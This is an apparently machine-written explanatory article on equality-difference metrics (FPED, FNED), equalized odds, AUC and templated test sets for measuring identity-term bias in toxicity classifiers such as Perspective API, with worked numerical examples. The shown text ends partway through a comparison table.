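# Equality-difference metrics for group bias in classifiers: error-rate gaps, AUC on templated test sets, and their limits

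## Identity terms and the errors of toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to be abusive. News sites and forums use these scores to hide comments or send them to human moderators, and AI developers use them to filter language models' training data and output. Many toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on texts that contain certain identity terms, which are words or phrases naming a demographic group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman". A classifier has identity-term bias if it performs differently on texts because of the identity terms they contain. Equality-difference metrics measure this bias by comparing a classifier's error rates across identity terms, and a related family of metrics compares the scores themselves.

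The metrics came out of Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that works on online abuse. In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service that scored the toxicity of comments sent to it by other software. In 2018 *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, reported that early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to clearly harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The technology site Engadget had already found that Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" 87% toxic, according to Fortune (2017). A Jigsaw slide deck shows a naively trained model scoring "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

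### How training data produces the bias

Dixon and colleagues trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same mix, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

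Pr(toxic | "gay") = Pr("gay" | toxic) × Pr(toxic) / Pr("gay") ≈ 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The result is about six times the average, though this is a rough figure because the inputs are rounded. On such data, a model that treats the word itself as evidence of toxicity will be right more often than not. The network could in principle have used context to distinguish an insult from a self-description, but training on so few harmless examples did little to encourage this.

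The skew varied widely between words. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice, while "black" was only slightly more common and "atheist" slightly less. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which plausibly made errors more likely on a five-word sentence.

Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the model with 4,620 added passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the most skewed terms. These additions brought the toxic share of the examples containing each term into line with the dataset's average at each comment length. The model's false positives were then spread more evenly across terms. Adding 4,620 random article passages did not have this effect, so the improvement came from balancing the data rather than enlarging it.

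The way researchers collect data can skew other datasets. Harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*), so dataset builders often search for keywords that tend to turn up abuse. This ties those keywords to the toxic label. In a test by the research group AlgorithmWatch (*Automated moderation tool from Google*), one harmless remark by a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. Differences in training data may explain the gaps.

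Ordinary testing did not catch the problem. Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Perspective's model did well on its test data and that Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels, yet users still found that harmless comments with identity terms scored as toxic. Test comments from the same source as the training comments share their skew, so a shortcut that works on the training comments will usually work on the test comments too.

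### Scores, thresholds and errors

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 comments, human raters consider 100 toxic. The classifier scores each comment, and the site flags every comment that scores above a threshold of 0.5.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly non-toxic | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier flags as toxic, here 45/900, or 5%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic texts that it fails to flag, here 20/100, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all texts that are toxic, here 10%. The raters' labels determine which texts count as toxic, so if the raters mislabel a text and the classifier gets it right, that counts as a classifier error.

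Suppose that 50 of the comments contain the word "gay", 20 of them toxic and 30 not, and that the classifier flags 19 of the toxic ones and 12 of the harmless ones. On these comments the FPR is 40% and the FNR is 5%. On the other 950 comments the FPR is 3.8% and the FNR is 23.8%. A word that raises scores produces this pattern, because it pushes more harmless comments above the threshold and leaves fewer toxic ones below it. The pattern doesn't show in the overall rates of 5% and 20%, because so few comments contain the word.

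Both rates depend on the threshold. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example from toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw data. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scores 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" scores 0.90. A site with a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second sentence. At 0.50 it would flag both, and at 0.95 neither, although the gap between the scores doesn't change.

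Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hate speech detectors with their own thresholds. They report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 samples about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. The earlier study's results showed no such pattern, and Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to their thresholds. However, the two counts total 595, more than the 486 texts that their design generates for any one group, so the size of the effect is in doubt.

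The share of flagged comments that are toxic depends on the base rate, although the definitions of FPR and FNR do not include it. In the invented batch, 80 of the 125 flagged comments are toxic, or 64%. With the same FPR and FNR, only about a third would be toxic at a base rate of 3%, and 94% would be toxic at a base rate of 50%, which is common in artificial test sets.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Suppose two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three non-toxic texts score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The toxic text scores higher in five of the six possible toxic/non-toxic pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means every toxic text scores higher than every non-toxic one, while random scores would give 0.5 on average.

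A classifier can be good at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones and still make many errors at a given threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written set of indirect hate speech, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83. At the threshold in use, it wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

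### Equalized odds

The idea that error rates should match across groups has a standard formulation in Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, whose main example was credit scoring. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its decision is independent of group membership once the true label is known. Write Y for the true label (1 for toxic), Ŷ for the decision (1 for flagged) and A for the group. Then for any two groups a and b,

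Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

When y = 0, the equation requires equal false-positive rates across groups. When y = 1, it requires the classifier to catch the same share of toxic texts in each group, and therefore to have equal false-negative rates. The invented classifier above meets neither requirement.

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, since both of its error rates are zero for every group. This is an advantage over demographic parity, an older criterion that requires the classifier to flag the same share of every group's texts. A perfect classifier violates demographic parity if one group's texts are toxic more often than another's. However, a classifier that makes many errors can also satisfy equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. A program that flags everything passes, because its FPR is 100% and its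 FNR is zero for every group.

The definition of equalized odds extends to scores. If the score is independent of the group given the true label, equalized odds holds at every threshold. Equal error rates at one threshold don't imply this independence, because error rates may still differ at other thresholds.

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. In moderation the favourable outcome is that a comment stays up, so the natural counterpart requires only equal false-positive rates. This is enough if the only concern is removing harmless comments, but not if leaving some groups exposed to abuse is also a concern.

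### Biased models and unfair uses

Dixon and colleagues use "unintended bias" for a property of a model and "unfairness" for harm that results from its use. Their example is a model that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold, toxic or not. If a site deletes all comments above the threshold, the bias harms people who want to discuss gay topics by making it hard to do so. If a site reviews every comment before publication, highest scores first, comments containing "gay" would be published sooner, and the bias would harm everyone else by delaying their comments. If moderators review comments in batches and publish each batch together, the bias may harm no one.

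Some sites that use toxicity classifiers show the score to a human moderator or send moderators only the borderline cases. Others, often short of staff, delete comments automatically, a practice Jigsaw discouraged. A measured error gap alone is therefore not enough to determine who is harmed or how badly.

A second distinction is between the group a comment's author belongs to and the group the comment mentions. Hardt and colleagues had in mind the group of the person being judged, who for comments would be the author. Sites seldom know their commenters' demographics, so Dixon and colleagues looked at the text, considering comments about a group and then, more narrowly, comments containing a particular identity term. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between bias by topic, as with the word "gay", and bias by dialect,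 where classifiers give higher scores to African-American English.

The group a comment mentions can differ from the group its author belongs to. A heterosexual person can write about gay people, and a comment in African-American English about the weather contains no identity term. Ghimire found an average toxicity score of 0.28 for 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 0.15 for 10,000 in Standard American English. No human had labelled those tweets for toxicity, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content. A metric built on identity terms would not detect this dialect gap.

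### The classifiers in use now

Perspective API still runs as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February and offers no direct help with migration. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers, so nobody can now identify or rerun the model that produced many of the published scores.

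Its work is now done by commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, by guard models such as Llama Guard, which check text against a written policy, and by general language models prompted for a verdict. The forum software maker Discourse is steering its users towards prompted models. Error rates can be computed for all of these, but AUC needs a meaningful score, and a prompted model may provide only its own stated confidence. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that one such model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, reported confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its wrong answers.

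Newer systems still show identity-term bias. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested five services, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's endpoint. Harmless texts linked to seven of nine identity groups were more likely to be flagged than other harmless texts; the exceptions were Christian and straight people. Wang and Song tested four prompted models from Chinese developers on sentences that differed only in the identity term. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 95%, and most differences in false positives shrank or vanished. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In these two models, terms for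 women made a flag less likely, the opposite of the effect seen with "I am a gay man".

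## False-positive and false-negative equality differences

A classifier either satisfies equalized odds or fails it, and on a finite test set almost every real classifier fails. Dixon and colleagues proposed two numbers that express how large the failure is. The false-positive equality difference (FPED) adds up, over all identity terms, the distance between the term's false-positive rate and the overall one. The false-negative equality difference (FNED) does the same with false-negative rates:

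FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR without a subscript are the rates on the whole test set, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on texts that contain the term t. The vertical bars make each gap count as positive, whether the term's rate is above or below the overall rate. Both sums are zero when every term's error rates equal the overall rates, and larger sums mean a larger departure from equalized odds at the threshold in use.

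Dixon and colleagues computed the sums on a test set of 77,000 sentences, which they built by inserting every identity term into the same labelled sentence templates. Every term therefore appears equally often, which simplifies the arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 200 harmless sentences for each of four identity terms. Classifier A wrongly flags 10 of the sentences containing "Canadian", 10 containing "old", 20 containing "Muslim" and 80 containing "gay", so its FPRs are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. The overall FPR is 120 false positives out of 800 sentences, or 0.15, which is also the mean of the four rates because the terms are equally frequent. The four rates differ from the overall FPR by 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.25, which add up to an FPED of 0.50.

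Classifier B also makes 120 false positives, but 55 fall on "gay", 55 on "Muslim" and 5 each on "old" and "Canadian".

| Identity term | FPR, classifier A | Gap from 0.15 | FPR, classifier B | Gap from 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| old | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Muslim | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| gay | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| **FPED** | | **0.50** | | **0.50** |

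Both classifiers have an FPED of 0.50, but their errors harm different people. Classifier A flags harmless sentences about gay people four times as often as harmless sentences about Muslims. Classifier B flags both equally often, at nearly twice the overall false-positive rate.

The totals are equal because FPED depends only on how many false positives exceed an even share, which here is 30 per term. Classifier A exceeds it by 50 on "gay", and classifier B exceeds it by 25 on "gay" and 25 on "Muslim". The total excess is 50 in both cases, and FPED is twice that number divided by the 200 sentences per term.

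FNED is calculated the same way from the toxic sentences. Suppose classifier A misses 30% of the toxic sentences containing "Canadian", 30% of those containing "old", 24% of those containing "Muslim" and 4% of those containing "gay". If each term has the same number of toxic sentences, the overall FNR is 22%, the gaps are 0.08, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.18, and the FNED is 0.36. Half of that comes from "gay", the term for which the classifier misses the fewest toxic sentences.

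### Properties of the sums

When terms are equally frequent, the gaps above the overall rate and the gaps below it have the same sum. Half of any FPED therefore comes from terms with fewer false positives than average, and the total does not show whether an outlying term has too many errors or unusually few. FPRs of 0.40, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.05 also give an FPED of 0.50, but here the outlying term has unusually few false positives and the other three have more than average.

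The remedy is to report the signed differences for each term separately. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) plotted FPRₜ − FPR and FNRₜ − FNR for individual terms. Their unmitigated model wrongly flagged harmless sentences with "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian" more often than average, and it missed toxic sentences with "straight" more often than average. A moderator would need to respond to these two problems differently, but the two summed metrics don't show which terms have which problem.

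The equality differences also do not reflect how high the error rates are. Adding 0.50 to each of classifier A's false-positive rates leaves FPED at 0.50, although the classifier would then wrongly flag 65% of harmless sentences instead of 15%. A useless classifier that flags every sentence has an FPED of zero.

FPED grows with the number of terms. If an evaluator adds four more terms with the same four false-positive rates as classifier A's original terms, the overall rate stays at 0.15 and FPED doubles to 1.00, though the classifier hasn't changed. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, argue that a fairness metric should not depend on how many groups an evaluator considers, because the results otherwise become incomparable and can look misleadingly high. In their tests of sentiment classifiers, age had three groups and disability had thirteen, so an unnormalized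 sum for disability would include more than four times as many gaps as one for age.

The sum depends on which terms are chosen as well as how many. The figures in Dixon and colleagues' paper show 50 terms. Ten of them name lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or other queer people, such as "gay", "homosexual", "lgbt", "lgbtq", "trans" and "transgender". Another eight name ages, such as "old", "older" and "elderly", and only one names Muslims. A classifier that over-flags everything to do with homosexuality therefore adds several large gaps to the sum, while one that over-flags sentences about Muslims adds only one. This weighting follows from how many synonyms the list contains, whether or not anyone intended it.

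Dividing by the number of terms makes lists of different lengths more comparable, but it can hide a serious problem. Suppose an evaluator adds 46 terms to classifier A's test, each with an FPR of exactly 0.15. FPED stays at 0.50, but the mean gap falls from 0.125 to 0.01, even though the classifier still flags 40% of harmless sentences about gay people.

#### Bounds

When a test set consists of just two groups, FPED equals the gap between their false-positive rates. The overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, even if the groups differ in size, so its distances from them add up to the gap. If the groups are equal in size, each distance is half the gap.

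For T equally frequent terms, FPED cannot exceed T/2. Write m for the overall FPR and r for one term's FPR. Since r lies between 0 and 1,

|r − m| ≤ r(1 − m) + (1 − r)m.

The rates average m, so adding this up over all T terms gives

FPED ≤ Tm(1 − m) + T(1 − m)m = 2Tm(1 − m).

The product m(1 − m) is at most 1/4, so the right-hand side is at most T/2. FPED reaches T/2 only if the classifier flags every harmless sentence for half the terms and none for the other half. The maximum FPED is therefore 2 with four terms and 25 with 50 terms. The same bounds apply to FNED.

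The intermediate bound, 2Tm(1 − m), is often more informative than T/2, because a classifier with few false positives cannot have a large FPED. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on part of a set of 1.8 million comments and tested it on Dixon and colleagues' templated sentences. The model had an overall FPR of 0.035 and an FPED of 3.088, close to the maximum of about 3.4 for 50 terms at that FPR. This suggests that the model flagged harmless sentences nearly every time they contained one of a handful of terms, and almost never when they contained one of the others. After the researchers reweighted the training data, the overall FPR was 0.001 and the FPED was 0.085, with a maximum of about 0.1. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from the overall drop in false positives, and those that remained may have been just as concentrated in a few terms.

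#### Unequal groups

Templated test sets give every term the same number of sentences, but in real comments some terms are much more frequent than others, and a very frequent term pulls the overall rate towards its own. If classifier A's four rates stay the same but "gay" appears in 1,400 of 2,000 harmless sentences and the other terms in 200 each, the overall FPR rises to 0.30. The gap for "gay" shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10, the gaps for the other terms grow to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and FPED rises from 0.50 to 0.80. "Gay" now contributes the least to the sum, although it has by far the most false positives. If "Canadian" is the frequent term instead, the overall FPR is 0.09 and FPED is 0.40.

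Comparing each term with all the other texts avoids part of this distortion. If a term makes up a share w of the harmless texts, its gap from the overall rate is only (1 − w) times its gap from the rest. In the example, "gay" makes up 70% of these texts, so FPED shows only 30% of the real difference of 0.33. Unequal group sizes can also push FPED above the T/2 limit. If one huge group has no false positives and many tiny groups each have an FPR of 1, FPED approaches T − 1.

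### The effect of the threshold

FPED and FNED need yes-or-no decisions, so anyone who computes them from scores must first choose a threshold. Take twelve harmless sentences, four for each of three terms, with these invented scores:

| Identity term | Scores |
|---|---|
| gay | 0.35, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 |
| Muslim | 0.15, 0.25, 0.45, 0.85 |
| Canadian | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 |

The scores stay fixed while the threshold moves:

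| Threshold | FPR, "gay" | FPR, "Muslim" | FPR, "Canadian" | Overall FPR | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the threshold rises, FPED falls from 1.00 to zero and the worst-affected term changes. At a threshold of 0.5 it is "gay", which has high scores throughout. At 0.8 it is "Muslim", because one sentence scores 0.85. A site that runs the classifier at 0.9 has no false positives on these sentences, but a site that runs it at 0.5 still does.

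A single fixed threshold is also a poor basis for comparing models. If a developer halves every score, the sentences keep the same order and the AUC does not change. But at a threshold of 0.5, the FPED drops from 0.83 to zero because no harmless sentence now scores above 0.43.

Dixon and colleagues gave each model its own equal error rate threshold. Raising a threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, and the two rates are equal at the equal error rate threshold. If a developer halves every score, this threshold halves too, and FPED stays the same. The researchers found each model's threshold on a general test set of 31,866 ordinary Wikipedia comments and then applied it to the templated sentences.

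They give no reason for using the general set, but it is a sensible choice because a site tunes its threshold on its usual traffic and then applies it to whatever arrives. A threshold tuned on the templated sentences would partly adapt to the errors under study. If identity terms raised the score of every templated sentence, the threshold would rise too, and the results would not show the increase.

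Setting the threshold so that the two error rates are equal is still somewhat artificial. In the general test set, harmless comments outnumbered toxic ones by more than nine to one, so at that threshold the classifier would wrongly flag more than nine harmless comments for every toxic one it missed. A site that deletes comments automatically would probably prefer a higher threshold, where the gaps between terms could be quite different. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later proposed metrics that compare the scores directly and need no threshold.

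A prompted language model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, but its error gaps can shift with the wording of the prompt. Wang and Song reran their four models with the benchmark's definition of hate speech in the prompt. One model began to miss more hateful statements about immigrants, whom the definition does not mention. The models that had missed more hateful statements about women still did, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic.

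### Dixon and colleagues' mitigation experiment

The experiment that introduced these metrics compared three versions of a convolutional neural network, a type of model that detects short patterns of words. Dixon and colleagues trained the baseline on the Wikipedia comments alone. They trained the mitigated version on the comments plus the presumed harmless passages that balanced the identity terms, and the control version on the comments plus an equal number of random passages. Human raters checked 1,000 of the presumed harmless texts and confirmed that 99.5% were harmless. Because training involves chance, the researchers trained each version ten times.

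| Measure | Baseline | Random control | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED, as published | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED, as published | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Mean AUC, general test set | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Mean AUC, templated test set | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The balanced data cut FPED by 29% and FNED by 16%, with almost no change in AUC on ordinary comments. The random passages raised FPED by 5% and barely changed FNED, so the balanced data reduced FPED by about six times as much as irrelevant data changed it. This comparison is rough because the paper gives one total per version and no measure of how much the totals varied between runs. Each model also had its own threshold, so small differences between thresholds may account for some of the change.

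FNED fell after mitigation, which eases one concern about the added passages. They were all harmless, and teaching a model that "gay" often appears in harmless text could have led it to miss more abuse containing the word. FNED could have risen if the miss rate for such terms had gone from unusually low to unusually high. The baseline had probably scored texts with these terms too high, so it missed less abuse with them than with other terms, and lower scores brought their miss rates closer to the average. The published totals can't confirm this because they don't show whether each term's miss rate was above or below the average.

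#### The scale of the published totals

The three published FPED totals are too large to be the FPED of one model. Each gap between rates is at most 1, so the gaps for 50 terms can add up to at most 50, or 25 if the terms are equally frequent. All three totals exceed 50, so they must combine several models or use some other scale.

The most likely explanation is that Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps from all ten training runs. The baseline's FPED would then be about 7.4 per model, an average gap of about 15 percentage points per term. The mitigated version's would be about 5.3, or 11 points per term. FNED would be 3.7 per model for the baseline and 3.1 for the mitigated version.

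This is an inference, though Zhang and colleagues' paper supports it. They reprint the results as 7.413 and 5.294 for FPED and 3.673 and 3.073 for FNED, exactly a tenth of the published figures, without explaining the conversion. They also used Dixon and colleagues' released code and describe all their results as averages of ten runs. A notebook from Dixon's team, Google's *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (2018), groups training runs of the same model into "model families" and reports one equality difference per family. This is consistent with the inference but does not confirm it, because the notebook uses pinned AUC, a threshold-free metric from Dixon and colleagues' paper, and squares the gaps.

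The percentage reductions are the same on either scale, but the factor of ten matters when comparing a new result with the original. Zhang and colleagues report an FPED of 4.798 for their own method on the same task, which is a modest improvement on 5.294 but an implausibly large one on 52.94.

Chance differences between terms also increase the sum, because it adds the absolute value of each gap. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) treats this as a statistical bias in summary measures of group disparity.

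### Other ways to summarize the gaps

Once an evaluator has the error rate for each term, FPED is one of many possible summaries. Several alternatives distinguish the two classifiers from the worked example:

| Summary of the false-positive rates | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps from the overall rate (FPED) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean gap from the overall rate | 0.125 | 0.125 |
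| Largest gap from the overall rate | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Highest rate minus lowest rate | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 0.085 | 0.0625 |
| Mean gap between pairs of terms | 0.183 | 0.167 |

The largest gap suits an evaluator who wants no group to fare badly, and adding terms with average rates does not dilute it. However, it reflects a single term, so it would not change if the classifier became moderately worse for several others. Squaring gives large gaps more weight without ignoring small ones, but the result is hard to interpret because a value such as 0.085 is not a difference in any group's error rate.

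Czarnowska and colleagues put this variety into order. They reviewed 146 papers on social bias in language technology, found 26 suitable metrics and expressed 22 of them in a common form. Each metric has a scoring function, such as the false-positive rate, and a comparison function, such as the absolute difference. The metrics then fall into three families according to what they compare:

- Pairwise comparison metrics compare every group with every other group and usually average the results. They measure how far apart two randomly chosen groups are. Fifty terms make 1,225 pairs.
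- Background comparison metrics compare each group with a background, which may be the whole test set, everything outside the group or a privileged group. FPED and FNED belong here, with the whole test set as background and no division by the number of groups.
- Multi-group comparison metrics take all the groups' scores at once and return one measure of spread, such as the standard deviation or the range.

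A background comparison can also return one value per group instead of adding the values together. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting per-group results whenever possible, because a combined figure hides a problem that affects only a few groups. They also found that only two of the 15 metrics that can handle more than two groups have a sign showing which way the bias runs.

Some metrics use a ratio instead of a difference, which can exaggerate a gap when both rates are low. FPRs of 0.4% and 0.1% differ by a factor of four, but the difference affects three harmless texts in a thousand. When both rates are high, a ratio can make a gap look small. Rates of 90% and 75% differ by 15 percentage points, but their ratio is only 1.2. A difference is easier to interpret without the original rates.

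#### Differences within one sentence

FPED pools all the sentences for each term before comparing terms, which can hide a term's effect on individual sentences. Suppose a classifier flags the harmless sentence "I am a ___ person" only when the blank is filled with "gay", and "___ people are just like everyone else" only when it is filled with "Muslim". Each term has an FPR of 50% and FPED is zero, yet the identity term changed the decision in both sentences. Czarnowska and colleagues call metrics that compare versions of the same sentence "counterfactual metrics" and those that compare pooled results "group metrics".

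Wang and Song found that changing only the identity term changed the verdict on 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4 Preview but on only 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. For each of seven groups, they also took the group's error rate and subtracted the mean error rate of the other six on the same templates. This gave Hy4 Preview a gap of 8.3 percentage points for women and 2.9 points for immigrants. They resampled the templates to calculate a margin of uncertainty for each figure.

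These figures give a minimum for FNED. With seven equal groups, a group's gap from the overall rate is six-sevenths of its gap from the other groups, so women and immigrants are about 7.1 and 2.5 points above the overall rate. The gaps below the overall rate must add up to the same total as those above it, so FNED is at least 0.19. A reader could not tell from FNED alone that the problem mostly concerned women.

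#### Combining the two sums

False-positive and false-negative gaps can be quite different for the same group. In one of Czarnowska and colleagues' sentiment classifiers, sentences about cisgender people (people whose gender matches their sex at birth) showed a marked gap in FNED but none in FPED.

Some researchers nonetheless add the two together. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) does so to measure stereotypes in language models' answers to questions. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, it reports a combined score of 3.6 for Llama 2 trained with its own method and 5.6 for Llama 2 trained with a standard one. The scores do not show which kind of error accounts for the difference. In content moderation, adding the two would imply that a gap in wrongly flagged harmless comments matters exactly as much as an equal gap in missed abuse, and few moderators would assume that without argument.

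#### Current toolkits

Several fairness-testing toolkits tend to compare two groups rather than sum across many. IBM's *False positive rate difference evaluation metric* subtracts a reference group's FPR from the examined group's. AWS offers a signed difference in recall, the share of actual positives that a model catches, which equals 1 minus the false-negative rate. Oracle's toolkit is closer to FPED because it compares each subgroup with the rest of the population. It averages the results by default but can report the largest gap instead. In TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators*, a user picks a baseline group, compares the others with it and can view several thresholds on one graph to see how the results depend on the threshold.

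Google Cloud's *Model bias metrics for Agent Platform* gives an example of a model that screens college applicants. The model accepts 50 of 60 qualified Californians and all 20 qualified Floridians, and it rejects 120 of 140 unqualified Californians and 50 of 80 unqualified Floridians. The signed differences, Californians minus Floridians, are −0.17 for recall and 0.23 for specificity, the share of unqualified applicants correctly rejected. Since these are the only two groups, FNED is 0.17 and FPED is 0.23. The signs also show that the errors disadvantage qualified Californians and benefit unqualified Floridians.

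The meaning of the difference's sign depends on whether a positive decision is good or bad for the person. According to Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.false_positive_rate_diff*, which subtracts group b's FPR from group a's, a negative value indicates bias against group a. That is right for hiring or lending, where a false positive is an undeserved benefit. In toxicity detection, a false positive is a harm, so a negative value means group a fares better.

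## Templated test sets and the effect of their wording

To estimate a classifier's error rates for a term, an evaluator needs enough harmless and toxic sentences that contain it. Comments held out from the training data for testing often include too few. Zhang and colleagues report that only 868 of the 159,686 comments in the Wikipedia dataset contain "gay", and that 57.4% of those are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. That leaves about 370 harmless comments with the word, out of some 144,000 harmless comments overall. Wrongly flagging all 370 would raise a classifier's overall false-positive rate by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

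Held-out comments also have the same skew as the training data, so a biased model can do slightly better on them than an unbiased one. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of a classifier trained on 80% of 1.8 million comments from another platform. The unmodified version had an AUC of 0.928 on held-out comments and an FPED of 3.088 on templated sentences. Adding examples that balanced the identity terms cut FPED to 0.180 and left the held-out AUC at 0.928. Reweighting the training data cut FPED to 0.085 but lowered the held-out AUC to 0.922. A developer who looked only at held-out AUC would have seen no reason to add the balancing examples and would have rejected the reweighting.

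### Building a templated set

In a templated test set, the evaluator decides which words occur together. Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence patterns with a blank for the identity term and gave each pattern a label:

| Pattern | Label |
|---|---|
| I am a ___ person, ask me anything | Non-toxic |
| ___ people are just like everyone else | Non-toxic |
| I hate all ___ | Toxic |
| ___ people are gross and universally terrible | Toxic |

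They then inserted every term into every pattern. Each sentence has the same label as its pattern, so nobody has to rate the sentences individually. The test set has 50 terms and 77,000 sentences, so each term appears in 1,540 sentences, about half of them toxic.

A few patterns with more than one blank can produce this many sentences. In a later version of the set, one pattern is "[name] is a [adjective] [identity term]", which gives a sentence for every combination of the three. The adjective makes the sentence either harmless, as with "great", or toxic, as with "disgusting".

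In a templated test set, every term appears in the same sentences and has the same base rate. If harmless sentences with "gay" have a higher false-positive rate than those with "Canadian", the cause must therefore be the term or the way it combines with the surrounding words. With real comments, the gap might instead arise because the two words appear in different kinds of discussion.

Equal base rates also remove some conflicts between fairness criteria. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the label is independent of the identity term in the test set, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires that the same share of each group's flagged texts be truly toxic. For demographic parity, the proof starts from the share of a group's texts that the classifier flags:

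Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σᵧ Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) × Pr(Y = y | A = a)

Equalized odds makes the error rates the same for every group, and the templates make the share of toxic sentences the same, so the classifier flags the same share of each group's sentences. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% for every term. On the templated set, where half of each term's sentences are toxic, it flags 45% of them. With the same error rates and the base rates in the Wikipedia data, it would flag 50% of comments containing "gay" and 17% of all comments.

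### AUC over the whole set

Dixon and colleagues also computed AUC over all the templated sentences together. With 50 equally frequent terms, the two sentences in 49 of every 50 toxic/harmless pairs contain different terms. If "gay" raises scores, a harmless sentence about gay people may score higher than a toxic one about Canadians, which lowers the AUC.

The baseline had a mean AUC of 0.952, so it put 4.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.4% for the random control (AUC 0.946) and 4.0% for the mitigated version (AUC 0.960). The improvement is consistent with a reduction in identity-term bias, but as Dixon and colleagues acknowledge, a low AUC does not show which terms are affected.

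A low AUC may not come from identity terms at all. Take three invented classifiers and a test set with two harmless and two toxic sentences for each of two terms:

| Classifier | "gay", harmless | "gay", toxic | "Canadian", harmless | "Canadian", toxic | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |
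| E | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.75 |

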